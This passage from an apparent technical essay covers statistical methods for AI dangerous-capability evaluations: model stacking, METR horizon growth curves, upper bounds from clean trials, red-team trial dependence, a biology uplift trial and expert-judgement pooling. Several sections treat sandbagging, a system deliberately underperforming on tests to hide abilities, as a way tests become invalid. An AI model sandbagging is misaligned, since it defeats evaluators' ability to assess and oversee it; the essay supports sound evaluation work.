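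Some economists use the method with open lists anyway. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) acknowledges a "logical tension" in giving prior probabilities to models known to be false, but cites the statistician Edward George's view that averaging can still predict better than picking one model. Yao and colleagues found some support for this in a simulation where the outcome depended on 15 variables and each model used only one. Bayesian averaging always predicted better than selecting a single model, but its advantage disappeared as the data grew because averaging also ended up selecting a single model.

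### Stacking

Yao and colleagues recommend an alternative called stacking, which chooses the blend of models that best predicts results the models haven't seen. The analyst leaves out one result, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability that each model gives to the missing result. After doing this for every result, she chooses the weights *w* that maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) )

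where y₋ᵢ means all the results except the *i*th. No weight can be negative, and they must add up to 1. With METR's tasks, she would again leave out whole families.

The weights no longer represent the probability that each model is correct, so they need not concentrate on one model as the data grow. In the example with eight candidates, stacking settled on a blend. It predicted better than Bayesian averaging except in extremely small samples, and duplicate models did not affect it. It still could not recover the true distribution, because a blend of 60% of the candidate at 3 and 40% of the candidate at 4 has the right average but is too spread out. *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions* (2018) also points out that a weighted mixture cannot reproduce a true distribution that arose in some other way.

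Stacking can be unstable when data are scarce. In these simulations, the leave-one-out scores were poor with fewer than about five observations per effective parameter. Where practical, Yao and colleagues would rather build one larger model that contains the candidates as special cases, because models fitted separately can't share information.

A more serious problem for evaluators is that leave-one-out scoring assumes future results will come from the same distribution as past ones. The two curves described earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 nearly agree within METR's suite but give 22% and 11% on a 100-hour task. Stacking would choose weights using the tasks in the suite and then apply them to the 100-hour task, where nobody has checked either curve. Equal weights give 16.5%, and putting 70% on the shared-slope curve gives 14.3%. Any choice of weights gives an answer between 11% and 22%, though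 the truth could easily be outside that range.

Stacking also needs observed outcomes against which to score the models' predictions. An evaluator can check whether a system solved a task, but she may never learn whether it had the dangerous capability. Stacking can therefore help her choose among curves that predict test results, but it can't help her choose between the 2% and 10% estimates unless the models behind them also make different predictions about something she can observe.

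### Four growth curves for the same data

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, shows how much can depend on a choice that the data barely constrain. Its subject is how AI systems' abilities grow over time. METR estimates a horizon for each system and then draws a straight trend line through the logarithms of the horizons. The post instead fits the systems, tasks and trend together, using an item response model:

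P(system *i* solves task *j*) = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

As in the earlier item response formula, θ is ability, *b* is difficulty and *a* is how sharply a task separates systems. Difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, plus a random amount for each task. The random part is large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times longer. A system's ability depends on its release date, again with some random variation.

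The post tries four curves relating ability to release date. With the linear curve, the horizon grows exponentially, doubling about every 4.3 months. With the quadratic curve, it grows faster than exponentially. The power law allows growth either faster or slower than exponential, but the fit favoured faster growth. The saturating curve levels off at a ceiling.

All four curves fit the past about equally well. Their leave-one-out scores, which add up the log probabilities of the held-out results, differ by at most about 6 points. Taken at face value, though, that gap means the held-out results were about 400 times (e⁶) as probable under the highest-scoring curve as under the lowest-scoring one. A simple scheme that turns these scores directly into weights would give the highest-scoring curve 400 times the weight of the lowest.

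But the total comes from a limited sample of results, and a different sample could change the gap, so the post gives standard errors with the scores. Yao and colleagues correct the simple scheme for this sampling uncertainty, which moves the weights away from 0 and 1. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) adds that standard errors for differences between scores can be unreliable when models make similar predictions. The four curves make very similar predictions about past results, so their scores are a weak basis for choosing among them.

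The choice matters much more for the forecasts. The table gives the mean date at which each curve reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals. (The post connects 125 years with the AI Futures forecasters' idea of an automated coder.)

| Growth curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
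| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic forecasts differ by 10 months for a one-month horizon and by more than two and a half years for a 125-year horizon. An evaluator can't include a date from the saturating curve in an average, because that curve rarely reaches either horizon. She could average the four probabilities of reaching 125 years by, say, the end of 2031, but the result would depend mostly on weights she chose herself rather than estimated from the data.

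Forecasters sometimes have other grounds for their weights. Replying to Hilton in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, a member of a group that forecasts AI timelines explained that the group includes a faster-than-exponential curve mainly for conceptual reasons. The group had originally given this curve the same weight as the exponential one. Because the curve rests mainly on conceptual reasons, it is a structured model in the sense used earlier, and its weight is only as well justified as those reasons are.

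One of the METR staff who replied in the post's comments pointed out that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that the linear curve and a power law slightly faster than exponential would fit the whole period best. The post's author then refitted the curves with METR's older data included. Their scores differed by at most about 3 points, but the older systems added a bend that no single smooth curve fit well.

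They also disagreed about the 80% horizon, which according to the post METR overstates by roughly a factor of ten. METR's figure was 42 minutes for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5. The post's model gave about 110 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty for their length, but only about 5 minutes for tasks picked at random. The random-task figure is lower because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. The METR researcher replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, so its figure already reflects much of this variation in difficulty. The post's author admitted misdescribing METR's method but doubted that the method matched the random-task definition either.

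Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a Bayesian version of his own. He agreed that the random-task definition was right, but his 80% horizons for recent leading systems were about twice METR's. He suspected that the post's model counted noise in the human times as variation in difficulty, because it treated experts' guesses in the same way as timed attempts. By his rough count, people had been timed on only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks. METR had left Bayesian models out of its March sensitivity analysis. It thought they were relatively unlikely to move estimates outside its intervals, and Barry's results mostly stayed within those intervals.

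An average of the four growth curves would not reflect any of this disagreement, because all four use the same model of task difficulty. They also treat the human times as exact, which, according to the post, makes its intervals too narrow. And they all assume that difficulty is linear in the logarithm of human time, which Nguyen and Fithian later questioned. Averaging the curves accounts for uncertainty about the growth curve but not about these shared assumptions.

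In a follow-up to the post, Korenblit, a data-science undergraduate, added a line with one bend, which the post's author had wanted to try. The bend came in early 2024, and stacking gave the bent line 64% of the weight against a straight one. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win", since the two fitted almost equally well. That is a sensible way to read the weight, but a reader who saw only the combined forecast would not know how slight the evidence was.

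A better test of a forecasting model is to fit it to early data and see how well it predicts later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves this way on four measures of capability, including METR's horizons, starting with the earliest systems and refitting each curve as it added one observation at a time. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning systems (which work through a problem step by step before answering) and one for the rest. The line for reasoning systems rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, a single straight line did best.

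Epoch AI concluded that progress had probably sped up on those three measures, but it couldn't give a precise rate because several other accelerating curves also predicted well. Its main score covered predictions up to six months ahead, so the score is better evidence about the next six months than about when a system might reach a 125-year horizon.

A curve that fits past data well can mispredict even the next few months. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons and found that growth had already passed its fastest point. The paper noted that it hadn't tested the curve on new data and that its main aim was not an accurate forecast. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on such predictions, growth did not level off as predicted when the next system came out. One new system can't settle the long-run shape of the curve.

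### The chance that the argument is flawed

An evaluator who thinks the correct model may be missing can give that possibility a probability of its own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed this for scientific estimates of very unlikely catastrophes. A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, they argue, really gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

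P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is flawed. The overall probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, almost all of it from the possibility of a flaw. That is about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion.

Ord and colleagues applied this to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) later used the argument to consider how courts should treat such risks. It cites a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify an overall estimate that small.

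One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the probability as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues agree in general, but when the stated probability is tiny, almost any estimate that assumes the argument is flawed will be higher. The 6% average in the running case is not tiny. If the evaluator thinks a flaw has a one-in-a-thousand chance and would make the capability 50% likely, her estimate rises only to 6.04%. The formula changes her estimate noticeably only if flaws are much more likely than that.

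They may well be. If there is a 10% chance that neither model is right, and the capability would then be 50% likely, the estimate is

0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 50% = 10.4%

If the capability is only 20% likely in that case, the estimate is 7.4%. A developer who wants to minimise expected loss would accept a loss of 8 units to have the safeguards if the estimate were 10.4%, but not if it were 7.4%. A loss of 12 units would not be worth accepting at either estimate.

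### Justifying the number for the missing case

The evaluator needs two numbers: the chance that the models are wrong, and the chance that the capability is present if they are. She has more evidence for the chance that the models are wrong. Ord and colleagues suggest breaking an argument into its background theory, the model built on that theory, and the calculations. If *T*, *M* and *C* mean that each of these is good enough for the purpose,

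P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

For an AI evaluation, the theory might be that a system's behaviour under test shows what it can do, and the model might be a curve linking task length to success. If an evaluator gave the theory a 95% chance of being right, the model 96% and the calculations 99%, the argument would have about a 90% chance of being sound. These percentages are invented, but the evaluator can question each one separately.

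She can also look at how often similar work has gone wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results. They also cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model* corrects an earlier post on METR's data that had found the opposite because of a serious error.

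Error rates like these are only a rough guide, because they leave out undiscovered flaws and include many harmless ones. METR's mistaken penalty on steep slopes changed recent horizons by up to 20%, which would matter only if a horizon were close to a limit. An evaluator needs to know the chance of a flaw large enough to affect her decision, and no published rate measures that.

It is harder to justify a figure for the chance that the capability is present if the models are wrong. The fact that the capability is either present or absent doesn't justify 50%, because the same reasoning would give 50% to both "can attack a power grid" and "can attack a power grid without human help", although the second ability is narrower and should usually be less likely. The evaluator could instead return to what she believed before the test. That makes sense if the test was uninformative, but not if the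 system deliberately held back, because a system that does so probably has abilities it didn't show.

It helps to consider those possibilities separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of the chance of a flaw comes from sandbagging and the rest from an uninformative test. If the model is sandbagging, the capability is 80% likely. If the test is uninformative, she keeps her prior belief of 10%. The figure for the missing case is then 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10% = 31%, and her overall estimate is 8.5%. She has partly turned an unspecified worry into two rough models that she could test further, for instance by looking for signs of sandbagging.

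Bayesian averaging can't raise or lower the weight of an unspecified alternative, because the calculation requires the probability each model gave to the results, and "something else" gives them no definite probability. If every listed model predicts badly, the evaluator has good reason to raise her probability that they are all wrong, but she must decide by how much. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can fully allow for its own flaws, so the numbers she puts into the formula may be flawed too.

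She doesn't always need to choose a number for the missing case. If the chance that the models are wrong is below about 2%, the overall estimate stays under 8% whatever she assumes. With a 10% chance, the estimate ranges from 5.4%, if the capability is certainly absent when the models are wrong, to 15.4%, if it is certainly present. That range includes both the 8% and the 12% thresholds, so her assumption can affect whether the estimate crosses them.

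Independent evidence could greatly reduce the chance that every argument for an estimate is flawed. If two arguments support the 6% estimate, and each has a 10% chance of being flawed for unrelated reasons, there is only a 1% chance that both are flawed. Two curves fitted to the same test results would not be independent, because a system that deliberately underperformed on the tests would make both curves misleading. A test of the system and a separate study of what people achieve with its help would be more independent, although a system could underperform deliberately in both.

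If she can't reduce the chance of a flaw below 10%, she can still work out how likely the capability would have to be, if the models are wrong, to justify the safeguards. The threshold is 26% for the 8-unit safeguards and 66% for the 12-unit safeguards. Her colleagues may disagree about whether the right figure is 35% or 50% and still agree that it is above 26%.

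## Reading a test that found no dangerous capability

Suppose an evaluator gives a system 100 hacking tasks and it completes none. She can't conclude that its success rate is zero, because a system with a 1% success rate would have more than a one-in-three chance of failing all 100. But she can work out which success rates would make that result unlikely.

### What 100 failures prove

If every trial has the same chance of success, *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of no success in *n* trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

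p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 100 trials are clean, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 2.95%, close to the 3% given by the rule of three (3/*n*). A system with a true rate of 3% or more would produce 100 clean trials less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3%. To calculate that probability, the evaluator also needs to estimate how likely the various rates were before the test.

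A bound of 3% may not be very reassuring. If the true rate were just under 3%, someone who made another 100 attempts would have almost a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Where attempts are easy to repeat, an evaluator needs a much lower bound. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that excluding a rate of 1% takes 299 clean trials, excluding 0.1% takes about 3,000, and excluding 0.01% takes about 30,000.

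Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, sets out a formal test for claims that a capability is absent. The evaluator chooses a threshold success rate, p₀, runs *n* independent trials and counts the successes. She assumes that the system's true success rate is at least p₀, and rejects that assumption only if it would make so few successes very unlikely. The burden of proof is therefore on the claim that the capability is absent. An evaluator who can't meet it can't rule the capability out, but she hasn't shown that it is present either. OpenAI was in this position with Astra in August 2026.

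With a threshold of 1% and the usual 5% error rate, an exact test of this kind requires 299 trials if there are no successes and 473 if there is one. Even a system with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, would fail the 299-trial test about 26% of the time by succeeding at least once.

The evaluator also can't run 299 trials, see one success, and continue to 473. A system exactly at the threshold would then pass at one stage or the other 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer a sequential test that lets her check the results as they come in. It gives the same guarantees and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

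Testing for several capabilities creates a similar problem. If ten capabilities were all exactly at the threshold and the tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one would pass by luck. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections. The simpler one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of capabilities, so with ten capabilities, each would need 528 clean trials instead of 299.

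Applying these tools to published evaluations showed that several widely cited negative findings had too little statistical power to detect capabilities at the thresholds their policy claims implied. The systems may lack those capabilities, but the trials didn't establish that.

### Dependent trials, missing tasks and weak elicitation

These calculations hold only if the model of the trials is right. Suppose the 100 trials were ten attempts at each of ten tasks. If the system always succeeds or always fails at a given task, repeating the task adds no information, and ten tasks without a success give an upper bound of 26%. METR's results for GPT-5 were partly like this.

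When repeated attempts are only partly alike, statisticians use an approximate correction:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of attempts in each group, and ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same group. With ten attempts per task and a correlation of 0.1, 100 trials give as much information as about 53 independent trials, and the bound rises to roughly 5.5%.

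Trials are particularly easy to overcount in red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour from a system. Kaur points out that a tester who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. To get a second, someone has to start again without using what the first tester learned. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how closely related the trials were.

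Even independent trials measure performance only on the kinds of task in the test. Suppose the test leaves out a tenth of the tasks an attacker would attempt. A clean result limits the success rate on the other nine tenths to about 3%, but the system might succeed at every task of the missing kind, so the bound on its overall success rate is about 13%.

Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison can't show how well the tests represent misuse. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' requests to use instead.

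The evaluator may not know what kinds of failure to look for. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) propose a way to bound the chance that the next session with a system will reveal a new kind of failure. They start from the Good-Turing estimator. If 100 sessions reveal five kinds of failure that have each occurred only once, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next session is 5%. They replace this estimate with an upper bound that remains valid however often a developer checks it.

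Their basic method requires independent sessions that represent how people will use the system. An extension allows the mix of tasks in testing to differ from the mix in use, if the developer knows how the two are related. This could work well for a coding assistant with many past sessions to sample from, but it is harder to apply to attackers, whose requests nobody has sampled properly.

Weak capability elicitation can have a larger effect than any of these problems. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the instances of a common type of memory flaw. With better scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. More trials with the original scaffolding would have measured the 5% rate more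 precisely but would not have shown that the model could reach 71%.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. They are right that no method can show that elicitation has reached its limit. But a test that finds no dangerous capability can still be useful evidence if the same procedure usually finds the capability in systems known to have it.

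Readers of published research often can't tell how hard the researchers tried. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that tested language systems in fields such as medicine and law. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, and only 21% of the full papers on reasoning systems disclosed whether the reasoning was switched on. The median paper tested a system that scored about 10 points below the best one available on Epoch AI's capability index. The gap was only 3.5 points among papers that stated when they ran their tests, so the larger figure may partly reflect guesses about dates. *Frontier Lag* did not rerun any tests, so it does not show how many negative findings would change with a better system.

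### A 10% chance that the test is invalid

When an evaluator interprets a clean result, she can account for the chance that the whole test is invalid. Suppose that before the test she thinks there is a 20% chance that the system has the capability and a 10% chance that the test is invalid. Assume also that a valid test always detects the capability, an invalid test never does, and neither gives false alarms.

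There are then two ways to get a clean result. The capability may be absent, which has a probability of 80%. Or it may be present while the test is invalid, which has a probability of 20% × 10% = 2%. The probability that the capability is present after a clean result is therefore

0.02 / (0.80 + 0.02) = 2.4%

The test has been very useful, but repeating it can't lower the probability further, because an invalid test would miss the capability every time. The remaining probability comes entirely from the case in which the method fails, as in Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments.

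The same limit appears if a valid test is imperfect. The table assumes that a system with the capability succeeds in 3% of a valid test's trials.

| Clean trials | Probability of the capability if the test is certainly valid | Probability with a 10% chance that it is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| 200 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 0.003% | 2.4% |

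After 200 trials, an evaluator who is certain that the test is valid can almost rule out the capability. If she allows that the test may be invalid, she has already learned nearly all she can from it and should spend the rest of her budget on something else.

In the running case, the initial 20% is high enough to justify either the 8-unit or the 12-unit safeguards, but the 2.4% after a clean result justifies neither, so the result would change the developer's decision. The 8-unit safeguards would still be worth having after a clean result only if the chance that the test is invalid were above about 35%. For the 12-unit safeguards, that chance would have to be above about 55%.

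This calculation treats the test as equally likely to be invalid whether or not the capability is present. But when the capability is absent, an invalid test gives the same clean result as a valid one, so the answer depends only on how often the test is invalid for systems that have the capability. Suppose it is invalid for 30% of those systems and 5% of the rest. The overall chance of an invalid test is still 10%, but the probability of the capability after a clean result is now 7%. Deliberate underperformance would create this pattern, because a system can only hide a capability it has.

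Results that agree too well can weaken a conclusion. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this with police line-ups. In its example, a witness picks a guilty suspect from a fair line-up 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a biased line-up, the witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who all pick the suspect are weaker evidence of guilt than three who do. Ten witnesses would rarely all pick even a guilty suspect from a fair line-up, so their agreement raises the probability of bias from 0.01% to nearly 5%, and picks from a biased line-up are no evidence of guilt.

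The evaluator could face the same problem if systems without the capability sometimes passed a trial by luck. Suppose they would pass 1% of the trials of a valid test, and the other assumptions of the first calculation still hold. After 100 clean trials, the probability of the capability is 5.5%. After 500, it is 19%, close to its starting value, because 500 trials without a lucky pass mean the test is probably broken, and a broken test provides almost no evidence about the capability. She could have detected the problem much sooner by including tasks that the system should certainly be able to do.

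### A laboratory trial with two readings

A test can also be uninformative because too few people succeed, with or without AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI systems of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers. For eight weeks, the participants worked on their own with harmless materials on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

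The main endpoint, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completing the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The trial was much less informative than its designers intended. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the low success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

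A result that isn't statistically significant would therefore occur about 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and at least 95% of the time if it had no effect. An evaluator who considered only these two possibilities and initially gave the doubling a 20% chance should lower that estimate only to about 14% after such a result.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted several Bayesian models to the results from all five tasks. Their preferred model allowed for differences in participants' skill and treated AI's effects on the tasks as related, so results on one task informed the estimates for the others. It estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

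The two readings differ because they use the data to answer different questions. The main endpoint is whether someone finished the central sequence, which only nine people did. Someone who completed two of its three tasks counts the same as someone who completed none. The Bayesian model uses each person's result on each task, so it also reflects AI's apparent benefit in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

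Using that extra information requires assuming that the effects on different tasks are related. Participants' conversations with the systems give some reason to doubt how closely the effects are related. The systems gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got the DNA sequences wrong when participants had to assemble genetic material. The other Bayesian models gave similar overall estimates, but their estimates for individual tasks differed.

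Both intervals include no effect as well as a doubling, so neither reading shows that AI made no difference or that it produced a 1.4-fold improvement. The same Bayesian model directly estimated the effect on the whole sequence at 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. It would be a mistake to cube 1.42 for the three central tasks instead and conclude that AI nearly triples a novice's chance of finishing them all.

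Another exploratory analysis broke the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. This suggests that AI helped people get started and make progress. But the steps aren't independent tests, because someone who gets past an early step is more likely to reach the next.

Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to an AI system, so more skilled users might have got more help. The systems are also more than a year old. But the trial provided a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, which made the work easier than doing the whole project alone.

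### What each remedy can repair

Stronger elicitation makes a test less likely to miss a capability. Kaur shows why better elicitation can provide more evidence than extra prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the system is dangerous by nine. If prompts from a fixed set provoked harm 0.1% of the time from a dangerous system and 0.05% from an acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 harmless responses to reduce the odds by the same factor.

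But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable systems, its failure would reduce the odds by only a third. In a capability test, this could happen if expert testers supplied the missing skill themselves. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and an evaluator would have to measure her own. To measure the success rate for dangerous systems, she could try the procedure on a system known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such systems but almost never report how often their procedures succeed with them.

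Better elicitation can't make up for tasks that don't represent the danger. Evaluators also have to draw out as much capability as an attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs at this, especially if they can use versions of a system without safety training or train it further on dangerous tasks. They are less confident that evaluators can outdo states, and much of the evaluators' advantage would disappear if someone stole the system.

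A safety margin lowers the level at which the developer acts, without changing the measured capability. It works best against errors whose size the evaluator can estimate. For example, ErnestScribbler found that unrepresentative human times could shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. To allow for that, a developer with the invented ten-hour limit from earlier would act at about 4 hours 20 minutes.

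*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers can justify claims that a system is safe, says developers need a large margin to argue that a system lacks a dangerous ability. Barely failing the test offers little reassurance, because someone may improve the scaffolding after release. For GPT-4 Turbo, a threefold margin would have been far too small, because better scaffolding raised its single-attempt score 14-fold.

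Applying a margin to the score doesn't help when the score is zero, because scaling zero still gives zero. The evaluator has to build the margin into the tasks instead, by testing for easier skills that a system should acquire before the dangerous one. A system that fails even those should still be some way from the dangerous skill. This assumes that the easier skills come first, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that they might arrive at the same time as the dangerous one, or so shortly before it that the next scheduled test comes too late. An invalid test might also miss both the easier skills and the dangerous one. A wider margin will sometimes lead a developer to pay for safeguards it doesn't need.

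Adding a different kind of test can reduce the risk of being misled by an invalid test, which repeating the same test does not. In the calculation above, suppose the evaluator adds a second test that also has a 10% chance of being invalid, for unrelated reasons. If neither test finds the capability, the probability that the model has it falls from 2.4% to 0.25%. If half of each test's 10% comes from a cause that would invalidate both, the probability falls only to about 1.3%. The evaluator should therefore choose a second test that could fail for different reasons than the first, even if a more accurate test is available.

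*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists human uplift trials, like Hong and colleagues', as a possible test. A trial in a laboratory is a closer proxy for building a biological weapon than a multiple-choice exam, and it can reveal practical obstacles that an exam would miss. It is also slow and can be inconclusive. After eight weeks of work, Hong and colleagues' trial had only nine successes among 153 people, and its interval still included a doubling of the risk.

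## Eliciting and pooling expert judgements

Hong and colleagues' trial measured how much AI helped novices with laboratory work. To estimate the harm that might follow, an evaluator also needs to know how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. No capability test supplies those numbers, so she usually has to ask experts. Their answers also rest on models, but most of these are informal and nobody can refit them to data.

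Structured procedures make expert judgements easier to check. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, reviewed three well-established procedures and dismissed informal round-table discussion as unscientific. They knew of no experiment large enough to compare the three properly, so it isn't clear which works best.

### How experts' answers enter a risk model

In the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", each expert first studies the question and answers it alone. The group then discusses the answers, each expert privately revises her own, and an analyst combines the revised answers mathematically.

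Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use this protocol to estimate how AI changes the harm from cyberattacks. Their model has four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is a further product, with one term for each step of the attack.

For each factor, the experts see a baseline estimate for attackers who get no useful help from AI, along with past incidents and historical rates. They also see a task from a hacking benchmark, a standard set of test problems. They imagine an AI system that solves this task more than nine times out of ten, can also do easier tasks, and usually fails at harder ones. After considering what else such a system could do, they estimate the factor for attackers with full access to it. Repeating this for about five tasks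 of increasing difficulty links benchmark performance to risk.

An expert gives four numbers each time: her best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the truth lies between them. The analyst turns these into a probability distribution. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they use a relative called the PERT distribution, whose mean is

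(a + 4m + b) / 6

where *a* and *b* are the fitted limits and *m* is the most likely value. An expert whose best guess is 3 attempts a year, with fitted limits of 1 and 23, therefore has a mean of 6. An analyst who averaged best guesses would miss that difference.

A computer then simulates the whole model many times. In each run it picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions, so it never mixes answers from different experts. Suppose one expert expects 10 attacks a year, each with a 1% chance of success, and another expects 100 attacks, each with a 10% chance. They expect 0.1 and 10 successful attacks, so the average is about 5. Averaging each factor first would give 55 attacks with a 5.5% chance, or about 3 successes.

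The simulated spread describes uncertainty about average yearly harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that the method probably understates total harm if rare attacks cause most of it.

What a range means depends on the question. An expert can sensibly give a range for "Out of 100 such attacks, how many would succeed?" because the answer is a frequency. But "Does this system have the capability?" has a yes-or-no answer, and it is hard to say what a range around a 6% probability would mean. For one-off questions like this, Hanea and colleagues still recommend asking for a range, because it may make the expert consider how she could be wrong, but they would use only her best estimate in the calculation. They admit that researchers have not tested this advice enough.

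### Nine experts and one kind of attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the methodology to nine kinds of attack. They used human experts for only one, in which a criminal group steals and encrypts a small company's data and demands a ransom. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. With ten factors and five tasks, each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates with reasons, then revise them after an online discussion led by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

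The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because a probability can't exceed 1 but an estimate of damage has no upper limit.

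The experts also made errors that an average would hide. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had ignored it. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks, which implies that a system that could solve the hardest task would be no more useful to attackers than one that could solve only the easiest.

An expert whose estimate is far from the rest of the group's has some reason to be less certain, so Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so an evaluator can't interpret all nine experts' ranges the same way. An expert with a low correlation was not necessarily wrong, because an outlier may know something the others don't.

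Uncertainty about the total harm also grew with capability. The distribution had longer tails for a system that could solve every benchmark task, which nobody had yet seen in use, than for the best systems of the time. Both distributions were so skewed that at least three quarters of the simulated values fell below the mean. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

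A second expert can catch some errors. In a test for the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve baseline probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was about to review, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and planted errors may be easier to spot than a mistaken assumption that most people in the field share.

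### Three ways to pool

Picking experts at random with equal chances, as the simulation does, amounts to using a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights add up to 1. If two experts adopt the 2% and 10% models in the running case, equal weights give 6.0%.

The geometric mean of odds averages the same opinions on a different scale. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 2% is 1 to 49 and 10% is 1 to 9. The pooled odds are

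o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

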